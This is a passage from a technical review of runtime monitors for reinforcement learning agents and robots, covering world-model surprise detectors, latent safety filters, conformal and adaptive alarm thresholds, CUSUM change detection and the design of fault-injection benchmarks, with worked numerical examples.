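Prashant and colleagues detect changed transitions with five conditional variational autoencoders. Each one receives the previous state and the next state, then compresses and reconstructs the next state. The autoencoders are trained only on transitions that the policy produced in the original environment, so they reconstruct a next state well if it often followed that previous state in training. For example, they would reconstruct a speed of 3.0 m/s poorly if a cart had just been standing still, even if that speed was common in other circumstances.

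Because the autoencoders don't receive the action, they learn the combined result of the policy's choices and the environment's response. Engineers would therefore probably need to retrain them after changing the policy. The detector raises an alarm when all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold taken from errors on normal transitions.

In four simulated environments, Prashant and colleagues changed physical parameters such as gravity, mass and motor strength. The table compares the AUROCs of their detector, an earlier one based on an ensemble of dynamics models, and one that measures uncertainty in the estimated return.

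| Environment | Transition autoencoders | Dynamics models | Return uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | 0.714 | 0.632 | 0.583 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.376 |
| Pendulum | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.614 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.737 | 0.647 | 0.669 |

Both methods that model transitions did far better than return uncertainty on the four-legged robot. They performed almost equally there and on the pendulum, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from checking transitions rather than from using autoencoders. When Prashant and colleagues added random disturbances to the actions instead, another earlier detector, based on features of the time series, beat theirs in three of the four environments.

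The detection guarantee in the paper's title is weaker than it sounds. The threshold is a percentile of the errors on normal transitions, so it can control the share of normal transitions above it but not the share of abnormal ones, because the calibration includes no abnormal transitions. For a 95% detection rate, the published rule uses a threshold that 95% of the normal errors exceed. Requiring the errors from all five autoencoders to exceed it removes some of the false alarms, but Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate.

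Training the autoencoders on states two steps apart instead of one made detection more accurate but delayed it.

### A threshold from inside the world model

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) object in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* that choosing a threshold requires some idea of how large future changes will be, which nobody has for genuine novelty. They therefore use the world model to recompute the threshold at every step.

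Their main experiments use DreamerV2, an earlier version of Dreamer. It keeps a summary $h$ of the history, receives an image $x$, and describes the present with a latent state $z$. The method compares four probability distributions over $z$:

- $p(z \mid h, x)$ uses both the history and the new image, so it is the best-informed estimate.
- $p(z \mid h)$ uses only the history, so it is the prediction before the image arrives.
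- $p(z \mid h_0, x)$ uses the image with an empty history $h_0$.
- $p(z \mid h_0)$ uses neither the history nor the image.

In normal operation, the distributions should satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} D_{KL}\big[p(z \mid h,x)\,\|\,p(z \mid h)\big] \le{}& D_{KL}\big[p(z \mid h,x)\,\|\,p(z \mid h_0)\big] \\ &- D_{KL}\big[p(z \mid h,x)\,\|\,p(z \mid h_0,x)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

The left side is the *surprise*, the mismatch between the prediction and the best-informed estimate. The term with $p(z \mid h_0)$ on the right measures how wrong a blind guess would be, and the subtracted term measures how wrong an estimate from the image alone would be. The monitor raises an alarm when the surprise exceeds the difference between these two terms.

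Writing out the definitions shows what that difference means. The logarithms of $p(z \mid h,x)$ cancel, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(z \mid h,x)}\left[\log \frac{p(z \mid h_0,x)}{p(z \mid h_0)}\right].$$

The threshold is how much the image alone improves on a blind guess. If the image makes the estimate worse, the threshold is negative. Surprise can't be negative, so the monitor then raises an alarm regardless of the prediction.

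For the cart, suppose the latent state is its speed and the observation is the sensor reading. The prediction is a bell curve centred on 2.0 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the blind guess is one centred on 1.5 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the reading alone gives the same estimate as the reading and history together, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the subtracted term is zero. At a normal speed of 2.1 m/s, the surprise is 0.5, below the threshold of about 1.8. At 3.0 m/s, the surprise is 50, above the threshold of about 5.6, so the alarm sounds.

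The theoretical justification for the inequality assumes that the model is correct and that training has reduced the surprise to zero. Zollicoffer and colleagues also point out that $D_{KL}$ isn't a true distance, so the inequality can fail even without novelty. They support it mainly with experiments in which the surprise fell below the threshold and stayed there during training in unchanged environments.

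### Obvious changes and missed damping

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in their normal environments and then changed the games or the simulated robots. They compared their bound with an earlier method, RIQN (*recurrent implicit quantile network*), which uses several models to predict each feature of the next observation. RIQN measures the average distance between the predictions and the outcome, then feeds that distance into CUSUM, a test that accumulates evidence over time.

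The bound's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's ranged from 17% to 43% on the Atari video games and reached 68% on one of the control tasks. The table below gives selected results, with average delays in time steps.

| Change | Surprise: AUROC | Bound: delay | RIQN: AUROC | RIQN: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars become invisible | at least 0.99 | at most 0.01 | 0.938 | 2.87 |
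| Boxers swap places visually | at least 0.99 | at most 0.01 | 0.380 | 509.3 |
| One of the boxer's arms stops working | 0.708 | 52.6 | 0.505 | 347.5 |
| Gravity gradually strengthens | 0.949 | 45.8 | 0.390 | 157.3 |
| Walking robot: large friction increase | at least 0.99 | 5.93 | 0.722 | 13.6 |
| Four-legged robot: small damping increase | 0.512 | 89.8 | 0.426 | 94.3 |
| Four-legged robot: large damping increase | 0.507 | 112.9 | 0.489 | 103.0 |

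The surprise reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on seven of the 12 Atari changes. Most of these were plainly visible, such as recoloured cars or missing monkeys. Changes in physics gave more mixed results. The monitor quickly detected the walking robot's increased friction but almost completely missed the four-legged robot's increased joint damping (resistance to motion), and doubling the increase didn't help.

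The delays for damping may reflect chance rather than detection. A monitor that raised an alarm at random on 1% of steps would take 100 steps on average, about as long as the bound took. The world model's input was images of the robot, and the damping may have changed them too little from one frame to the next. The experiments also don't show how much the damping harmed the robot's performance, so some of the missed changes may have been unimportant.

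Zollicoffer and colleagues calculated the AUROC from the surprise alone, but the delay also depends on the moving threshold. RIQN sometimes had short delays because it raised alarms so often. For example, when damping increased on a cart that balances a pole, RIQN responded within about two to five steps, but its AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.54.

Results also depend on the world model. On the game with the cars, AUROCs ranged from 0.681 to 0.876 with a transformer-based model, compared with at least 0.985 for DreamerV2. The policy was little help because its entropy was only weakly related to the world model's surprise, whether or not the monitor detected novelty.

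Zollicoffer and colleagues mention the risk of experimenter bias but note that they developed their method before choosing the Atari and robot environments, which makes it less likely that they tailored it to those environments.

### The unseen side of a door

A monitor based on prediction error can also flag gaps in the training data as changes in the world. Zollicoffer and colleagues showed this in a small grid world where the agent opens a door to reach a goal. They disabled the goal and counted interactions with it as the truly novel transitions. Their bound identified transitions with an accuracy of only 0.49, and RIQN scored 0.21.

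During training, the policy quickly learned to go straight to the goal, so the world model's training data included few, if any, views of the door from behind. An agent that started on the right would see the door from that side, and the monitor would flag the unfamiliar view even though the door had not changed.

When the agent trained from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 0.91. The original alarm was still reasonable in one sense, because the world model had not learned that view. But an operator looking for a broken goal would have inspected the wrong thing. The fix also required knowing which part of the environment training had covered too little. More exploration can reduce such false alarms, but engineers can't cover every view or event that might matter later.

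### Becoming more cautious when predictions fail

Prediction error can be used to correct later predictions as well as to trigger an alarm. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) does this with the latest error, without retraining the model, much as a Kalman filter corrects its state estimate. This reduced prediction error by up to 76.4%. The method's proof of convergence assumes that the model's underlying error is bounded and stabilizes, so the proof may not apply if the world keeps changing.

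*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the prediction error to adjust a *safety filter*, which replaces a policy's action when the action looks dangerous. The filter relies on a function $V(z)$, learned inside a world model, that estimates how safe latent state $z$ is. A negative value means the model predicts failure even under the safest policy. Such a filter normally allows an action if the predicted next state's value is above a threshold.

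Cao and Bansal's filter also allows for the possibility that the prediction is wrong:

1. It measures the latest error $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert$, the distance between the latent state inferred from the new observation and the one the model had predicted.
2. It uses the errors so far to set a radius $r$, which grows when they become larger. *Adaptive conformal inference*, a method for adjusting error limits during operation, controls this step.
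3. It searches within that radius of the next predicted state for the lowest safety value:
$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert \le r} V(z).$$
4. If this value is at or below the threshold, a backup policy chooses the action.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the predicted state has a value of 0.40. If recent predictions have been accurate, the filter searches only a small radius around that state. The lowest value it finds might be 0.30, so the original action goes ahead. Large errors widen the search, which might then find a value of 0.05, and the backup policy would take over. Calibration data determine a maximum radius, because a wider search could include physically impossible states. The filter uses this maximum until it has measured some prediction errors.

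Cao and Bansal compared their filter with three others. LatentSafe doesn't adapt during deployment. UNISafe treats states with high ensemble disagreement as unsafe. ACoFi adjusts its threshold according to the gap between the learned safety value and its training target.

In one simulation, a car entered a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as the world model expected. The 1,500 training trajectories contained no such patch. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle, and a map of the scores showed no noticeable difference between the patch and the surrounding floor. ACoFi's score remained at zero for several steps after the car entered. Its safety value and training target came from the same wrong model, so they could agree while both were wrong about the car. The prediction error rose sharply, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the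 car away in time.

This example shows the weakness of disagreement, but it is only one case, and the car still had room to turn. In a larger simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories, of which 1,286 ended in failure. Cao and Bansal then changed the length of the model's time steps or delayed its observations.

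Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's method had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. After the changes, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it often stalled. Cao and Bansal suggest that the more complex task caused frequent disagreement, so UNISafe kept calling its safety policy and the arm made no progress.

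The paper's own method also left more episodes unfinished after the changes. The safety policy could move the arm away from the vase, but the original policy had not learned to resume the task from there. An unfinished task is usually better than a broken vase, so counting unfinished episodes separately from successes and failures shows a benefit of both methods that the success count misses. It also shows UNISafe's stalling, which the failure count misses.

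In the hardware tests, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed trajectories in each of three conditions with each of the four filters, 480 runs in total. They counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it preserved.

- *Normal conditions:* All four filters prevented a substantial number of failures.
- *A sudden jerk that threw the tomato out:* LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new method prevented many.
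- *Observations delayed by ten steps:* The new method still prevented many failures. The best of the other filters prevented half as many.

The jerk was an unfamiliar action, so ensemble disagreement could reveal it. The delayed images, about two thirds of a second old at 15 steps per second, still looked familiar. In the example Cao and Bansal show, UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold although the predictions were wrong. The delay is a realistic sensor fault, but it doesn't change the physics as a wet floor would. The test also replayed recorded actions, so the original policy wasn't responding to the filter's interventions, and UNISafe couldn't stall as it had in simulation.

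The extra search raised the average computation time to about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the other filters. This still fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second, but it could be too slow for a robot that has to react faster.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and does not formally guarantee safety. They prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the search radius, but it is loose for short runs. With the settings for the simulated arm, the error could exceed the radius on up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, and this limit holds only with a probability of at least 95%. The proof also assumes that new trajectories resemble those used for calibration. The filter can break that assumption when it intervenes, because its recovery movements may be missing from the calibration data.

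## Setting the alarm threshold

A score that ranks abnormal cases above normal ones almost perfectly can still make a poor alarm, because a deployed agent makes many decisions and nearly all of them are normal.

### Frequent checks and rare failures

Even a very low false-alarm rate per step adds up. At 50 decisions a second, a rate of 1 in 10,000 still gives the cart 18 false alarms an hour.

Rates per episode look better, but then the rarity of real failures matters. Suppose 1 episode in 200 leaves the competence region, and the monitor catches 75% of these and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of the others. Of 20,000 episodes, 100 leave the region and cause 75 alarms. The other 19,900 cause about 100 false alarms. Only 43% of the alarms are therefore real. In general, if a share $p$ of episodes leaves the region, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of real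 alarms is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 50%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it to 88%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that looks for computer break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* applies the same reasoning to cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings from even a sensitive system are false.

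Nobody knows $p$ for genuine novelty. If only 1 episode in 2,000 left the region, 7% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

### Calibrating on normal runs

*Conformal prediction* is a way to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms at a chosen rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the general recipe. For a monitor that should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of runs, it works like this:

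1. Record 99 normal runs that played no part in training.
2. For each run, note the highest score the monitor computed at any step.
3. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. During deployment, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds it.

This works because a new normal run under the same conditions is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when its highest score is ranked with the other 99. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. This holds regardless of what the score measures or how good it is.

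The argument holds only if the 100 runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent runs under unchanged conditions are exchangeable.

With $n$ runs and a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. The added 1 matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs and a 5% target, the threshold is the highest score. A plain 95% cut-off would use the 19th smallest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2 in 21, or 9.5%. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold meets the 5% target. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits this correction and so treats its error rate as approximate.

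Calibration uses whole runs because the steps within a run aren't exchangeable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* points out that each step depends on everything before it. Thousands of steps from one smooth aisle would reveal little about a bumpy one. A guarantee for whole runs is also more useful because, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* shows, it limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run.

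A single threshold for the whole run is simple but, as *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* notes, conservative. It has to be high enough for the moments when normal scores are highest. *Foresight* (2026), which monitors long manipulation tasks, therefore lets the threshold vary with time:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at time $t$, $\sigma_t$ measures how much those scores vary, and calibration sets $\hat q$. Suppose the cart's normal scores are about 0.50 ± 0.10 while it turns and 0.10 ± 0.02 on a straight stretch. With $\hat q = 3$, the thresholds are 0.80 and 0.16. A score of 0.40 on the straight stretch then triggers an alarm, but it would not with a constant threshold of 0.80. The drawback is that runs must follow roughly the same timetable. A cart that waited ten seconds for a pedestrian might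 turn while the low threshold applies, causing a false alarm.

### How many runs are enough

The 5% rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have recorded, so the set they did record may give a higher or lower rate. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of this rate. For 99 runs and a 5% target, it is a Beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95, so the monitor's true false-alarm rate has a 90% chance of being between about 2% and 9%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes.

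That is easy for photographs but hard for robots. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, monitored a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. They had 14 normal runs left after training and repeatedly split them in half, using one half to set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most 15% and the other to test it. Their best score, the uncertainty of a world model's predictions, caught 95.1% of failures with an average false-alarm rate of 12.1%, but that rate varied by 17 percentage points between splits.

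The guarantee should hold for any score, so even random scores should have met the 15% target, but in this test they caused false alarms in about 45% of normal runs. Ward and colleagues attribute such gaps to the small number of runs, which makes it easy to calibrate on an unrepresentative half of them. They also acknowledge that their approach violates the exchangeability assumption.

### Misses, and normal runs of a new kind

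Conformal calibration limits the false-alarm rate on normal data but not the rate of missed failures. A score of random numbers can have a 5% false-alarm rate, but it will catch only about 5% of failures. In one of Angelopoulos and Bates's examples, a detector with a 10% false-alarm target caught 70% of abusive online comments. They could measure that catch rate only because they had labelled examples of abuse.

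No such examples exist for a change that nobody anticipated, and the detection rate can even be lower than the false-alarm rate. This happened with ensemble disagreement on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor.

A calibrated threshold also doesn't make each alarm trustworthy, because when failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. In the example with 20,000 episodes, only 0.5% of normal episodes caused an alarm, yet more than half of all alarms were false. This undercuts the argument in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that anything above the threshold is reliably out-of-distribution because normal data rarely score so high.

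The guarantee is also an average over kinds of run. If 5% of the cart's runs are at night, a monitor could raise a false alarm in every night run and no day run, and still meet a 5% target. Engineers can fix this by calibrating a separate threshold for night runs, provided they realise that night runs differ.

New conditions can also invalidate the limit on false alarms, because runs under them aren't exchangeable with the calibration runs. For example, a monitor that scores images might raise an alarm in every run after the walls are repainted. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which is about monitoring robots on tasks they weren't trained for, notes that such tasks are by definition unavailable for calibration. Ward and colleagues say that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave can also affect the false-alarm rate.

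If engineers know how conditions have shifted, they can weight the calibration runs to match, for example by giving night runs more weight if the cart now works mostly at night. Weighting does not help with a condition that never occurred in those runs.

### A threshold that adapts

A fixed threshold can become outdated during a long deployment, for example as the cart's wheels wear down. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which sets the search radius in Cao and Bansal's safety filter, adjusts the threshold during operation. Gibbs and Candès developed it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) for forecasts whose outcomes become known at each step.

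The threshold at step $t$ is a value that a share $\alpha_t$ of earlier scores exceeded. The method then updates that share:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target rate, $\lambda$ is a step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest score exceeded the threshold and 0 if it didn't. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, a score above the threshold lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00475, which raises the threshold. A score below it raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.00025. Nineteen low scores cancel one high score, so $\alpha_t$ stays level only if 1 score in 20 exceeds the threshold. A larger $\lambda$ makes the threshold adapt faster but also fluctuate more.

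Gibbs and Candès prove that after $T$ steps,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

In the proof, summing all the updates gives a total excess or shortfall of high scores of $(\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1})/\lambda$. This total stays bounded because $\alpha_t$ never moves far outside the range from 0 to 1. When $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the threshold is infinite, so the next score can't exceed it and $\alpha_t$ rises again. The reverse happens when $\alpha_t$ goes above 1.

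The bound holds for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not. With the settings above and $\alpha_1 = 0.05$, it is $191/T$. At 50 steps a second, that is 19 percentage points after 20 seconds and 0.1 percentage points after an hour.

However, Gibbs and Candès point out that their bound on the average gives no information about a single time step. Five percent of an hour is three minutes, and the average would be the same if the high scores were spread evenly or all fell in the three minutes the cart spent on a wet floor. The update rule does prevent such a long streak, since 11 high scores in a row are enough to take $\alpha_t$ from 0.05 to below 0. But the cart, moving at 3.0 m/s, travels 0.66 m in the 0.22 seconds those 11 steps last, and that may be all the room it has.

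### Mistaking a lasting change for normal

An adaptive threshold also causes problems when the monitor uses it directly as an alarm. After those 11 high scores on the wet floor, the threshold is infinite and the alarm can't sound. If the cart stays on wet floors, their scores gradually fill the record used to compute the threshold, and the alarm rate returns to 5%, the same as on dry floors. The bound guarantees this return because it applies to all data, including data from a lasting and dangerous change.

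Whether this is a fault depends on how the threshold is used. A higher threshold makes Cao and Bansal's filter more cautious but makes an alarm less sensitive.

Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on the volatility of share prices. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, intervals from the fixed method failed to cover the actual volatility during the 2008 financial crisis, while coverage by the adaptive intervals stayed close to the 90% target. A forecast's intervals should widen in a crisis, but a monitor that adapted in the same way would soon have stopped reporting the crisis.

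Engineers can reduce the risk by keeping a fixed threshold alongside the adaptive one, or by treating a sharp fall in $\alpha_t$ as an alarm. The fixed threshold will cause more false alarms as the wheels wear, and a slow enough change won't cause a sharp fall. The score alone can't show whether a gradual rise comes from harmless wear or growing danger.

### Adding up small deviations

All these thresholds apply to one score at a time, so they are slow to detect a small but persistent change like the one on the damp floor. *CUSUM* (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, instead adds up evidence from successive observations.

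Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe how it works. Let $f_0$ be the distribution of observations in normal operation and $f_1$ the distribution after the change. The evidence from an observation $x$ is $\ell(x) = \log\,[f_1(x)/f_0(x)]$, which is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. The running total is

$$W_n = \max\big(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\big), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

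and the monitor raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. Resetting negative totals to zero keeps a long normal period from building up a deficit that later evidence would have to overcome.

If the gap between predicted and measured speed is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, and the damp floor raises its mean from 0 to 0.1 m/s, then $\ell$ is the gap, measured in standard deviations, minus 0.5. In the following run, the floor becomes damp before the third push and the threshold is 3.

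| Push | Gap (m/s) | Evidence $\ell$ | Total $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.06 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.03 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

The alarm comes at the sixth push, the fourth on the damp floor, although no single gap reaches two standard deviations.

### Trading delay against false alarms

With a threshold of 3, this monitor would take about six pushes to detect a damp floor, but on a dry floor it would raise a false alarm about once every 120 pushes. Raising the threshold to 5 would reduce false alarms to about one every 930 pushes and increase the detection delay to about ten pushes. At that same false-alarm rate, a monitor that judged each push separately would take about 50 pushes to detect the damp floor.

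Xie and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a shift of only a tenth of a standard deviation. CUSUM detected the shift after 60 observations with a threshold of 2. Lowering the threshold to 1 would have sped up detection, but it caused a false alarm long before the shift.

When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly

$$\frac{\log(\text{average number of steps between false alarms})}{D_{KL}(f_1\|f_0)},$$

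and no other method can do substantially better. The divergence in the denominator is 0.5 on the damp floor, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about $2.3/0.5 \approx 5$ pushes to the delay. On the wet floor, where the gap is ten standard deviations, the divergence is 50 and the extra delay is negligible. Engineers can therefore have both few false alarms and a quick response to large changes, but for small ones they have to choose.

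This optimality result assumes independent observations and a known $f_1$. When the change is novel, $f_1$ is unknown, so engineers have to decide which changes to look for. If the floor became sticky instead of damp, the gaps would be negative and the total above would stay near zero. A second sum can detect negative gaps, but it adds false alarms. Both sums might miss a change that affected only the variability of the gaps.

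Engineers also have to decide how large a change to ignore. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) uses a version of CUSUM that doesn't need $f_1$, with a parameter for how much the average reward may change before the sum starts to grow. If engineers set this parameter too low, the sum also grows during normal operation. The paper also shows that the detection delay depends on the policy, because some actions reveal a change sooner than others. For example, coasting gives a cart's detector little information about the floor.

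A detection delay means little without the matching false-alarm rate, because the two are linked. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector can achieve a short average detection time by raising an alarm immediately in every run, or by raising very few alarms, since the average covers only the failures it caught. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the point where a language model's text becomes false, avoids this problem by adjusting every detector to the same average interval between false alarms before comparing them. With the detectors matched this way, adding up evidence as CUSUM does shortened the delay by 3.4 tokens (word fragments), to about 12.

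## How monitors perform in tests

Experimenters cannot collect examples of changes that no one has thought of, so they test a monitor by letting a trained policy run normally and then introducing faults they have chosen. This measures how well the monitor detects those faults. The monitor's designers usually chose the faults themselves, so the results provide little evidence of how well it would detect changes they had not anticipated.

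### Planting faults in simulated robots

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built an early test set for reinforcement learning agents. They trained a policy in each of seven simulated environments, including the moon lander and several walking robots, and recorded 10,000 normal runs of each. They recorded 1,000 more runs for each of eight faults, switching the fault on at a random moment and leaving it on until the end. Four faults affected the sensors: random noise, readings stuck at zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and slow drift. The other four changed the physics by adding wind from the left, adding wind from the right, changing gravity, or altering parts, such as weakening the motors.

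Danesh and Fern wanted to know whether a monitor could give a warning before a crash, since the crash itself is easy to detect. So they used pilot runs to find changes that the policy would survive for a while. On the moon lander, the average return fell from 213.5 to between 81.0 and 185.8, depending on the fault.

This AUROC compares the scores after the fault with the scores before it within each run. Because the faulty steps always come later, any score that tends to rise during a run will appear to detect the fault, even if the fault has no effect on it.

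Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected to the faults themselves. Most earlier tests added fresh random noise at every step or made one constant change, such as stronger gravity. Dirt on a camera lens instead causes systematic errors that persist from one image to the next. To imitate this, they generated noise in which each error depends on an earlier one:

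$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise. With $\phi = 0.95$, an error of 0.10 m/s in the cart's speed reading would be followed, on average, by one of 0.095 m/s. The best existing detectors failed to identify such faults. Nasvytis and colleagues had expected this, because correlated noise may hardly affect the prediction error at any single step, and those detectors judged each step separately.

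The test's designers also built a detector, DEXTER, which calculates many statistics from a stretch of recent readings and looks for unusual values. It identified the new faults reliably, and adding CUSUM made it faster. The designers chose a wide range of statistics to avoid favouring any one fault. However, some of these measure the correlation between successive readings, which the new noise changes, so DEXTER was well equipped to find faults in this test.

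### Late steps, large faults and missing faults

In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues compare disturbed and undisturbed runs at the same time steps, so a monitor does not perform better just because its score rises over time.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested 15 detectors in six environments in a follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They labelled the later part of each undisturbed run as faulty, and eight of the detectors, including the one they were proposing, detected this nonexistent fault. The old comparison had also inflated the apparent benefit of giving their detector access to the agent's actions. The gain in AUROC was 0.09 in a pilot with a single policy, but 0.01 with same-time comparisons and ten separately trained policies per environment.

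A monitor's performance depends as much on the size of the fault as on the comparison. In OOD-RL-Bench, one fault multiplies every change in the moon lander's state by a constant. The table shows how well the best of the eight original detectors, an ensemble of dynamics models, detected this fault. The last column gives the share of normal steps that cause an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the faulty steps.

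| Multiplier | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.608 | 70% |
| 1.3 | 0.714 | 56% |
| 1.6 | 0.826 | 40% |
| 1.9 | 0.882 | 29% |
| 2.2 | 0.927 | 17% |

The benchmark's main results for this fault use the multiplier of 2.2. At the wet floor's multiplier of 1.5, the AUROC would be about 0.8 if the lander's results carried over. The ensemble had the best average AUROC over all nine faults, but it took an average of 272 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm, because Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score from normal validation data.

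In the follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues fixed the fault sizes before running any detector, so that seeing the results could not lead them to choose sizes that favoured their own method. They measured how much each fault changed the recorded data and chose five levels, from about 20% to 100% of the largest effect they could produce. At the lowest level, their new detector had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for the ensemble of dynamics models and 0.780 for DEXTER. At the highest levels the gaps were only 0.01 to 0.02, so a test with only large faults would have shown little difference between the three.

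They also announced their three main comparisons in advance, and one went against their new detector. The detector compares a model that predicts each transition forwards with one that predicts it backwards. The forward model alone did about as well and raised the alarm sooner, so they recommend using it by itself.

This design still left out difficult cases. Only four of the nine kinds of fault passed the check for a usable range of sizes in all six environments, and three of those four alter the recorded observations rather than how the world responds. Delayed observations and faults that affect only one action, the hardest kinds in the first study, each failed the check in four environments, so the new detector's overall AUROC of 0.958 excludes them. The detector scored only about 0.68 on delayed observations in the two environments where they passed, the moon lander and a simple video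 game.

The monitor's average delay of 11 steps is also less impressive than it sounds. Its threshold allowed alarms on 5% of normal steps, and a monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would take only about 20 steps on average to raise one.

A fairer test would use faults that a separate team designs and keeps secret until the monitor is final. These faults would be much closer to novel ones because the monitor's designers would not have thought of them, although somebody else would have. The test would also include harmless changes, such as repainted walls, and enough normal operation to show whether false alarms are rare enough for a deployed robot to tolerate.

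### A monitor on a humanoid robot

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with policies trained in simulation. A network with a memory of recent readings learns from normal simulated runs to output a mean and variance for each sensor reading. The monitor raises an alarm if any single reading, or the average over all of them, is much less likely than anything in the calibration data. It runs 50 times a second and needs 1.6 milliseconds per step.

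The simulated tests introduced 15 kinds of fault into the sensors, physics, motors, starting positions and software. The table shows the share of faulty runs in which each monitor raised an alarm, with thresholds that allowed false alarms in 0.5% of normal runs. The strongest alternative was an autoencoder with a memory.

| Task | RAPT | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing | 0.72 | 0.30 |
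| Walking at a set speed | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| First dance | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Second dance | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The two monitors differ more at a strict threshold than their average AUROCs, 0.92 and 0.77, suggest. Checking each reading separately was the most important design choice, and it improved detection by 14.3% compared with averaging all readings. A fault in one joint may affect only a few readings, so averaging them with the rest makes the fault harder to detect.

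Between a quarter and a third of the faulty runs still caused no alarm. The mix of runs was also unrealistic, because half had a fault. With RAPT's average detection rate of 0.72, more than 99% of alarms would be real in such a mix, compared with 42% if only 1 run in 200 had a fault.

On the physical robot, Munn and colleagues set RAPT's thresholds from three normal runs of one minute each. They then made 78 test runs, 15 without a fault and 63 with faults such as pushes, collisions, extra loads, delays and failed motors. RAPT detected 54 of the 63 faults, or 56 (89%) with an added check for readings outside their normal range. The three other detectors they ran on the same recordings each caught between 16 and 18. The hardware results don't list the seven misses by type of fault, so the monitor could nearly always miss one type despite detecting 89% overall.

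There was one false alarm in the 15 normal runs, a rate of 6.7%, but so few runs say little about the true rate. If that rate is $f$ and the runs are independent, the probability of at most one false alarm is

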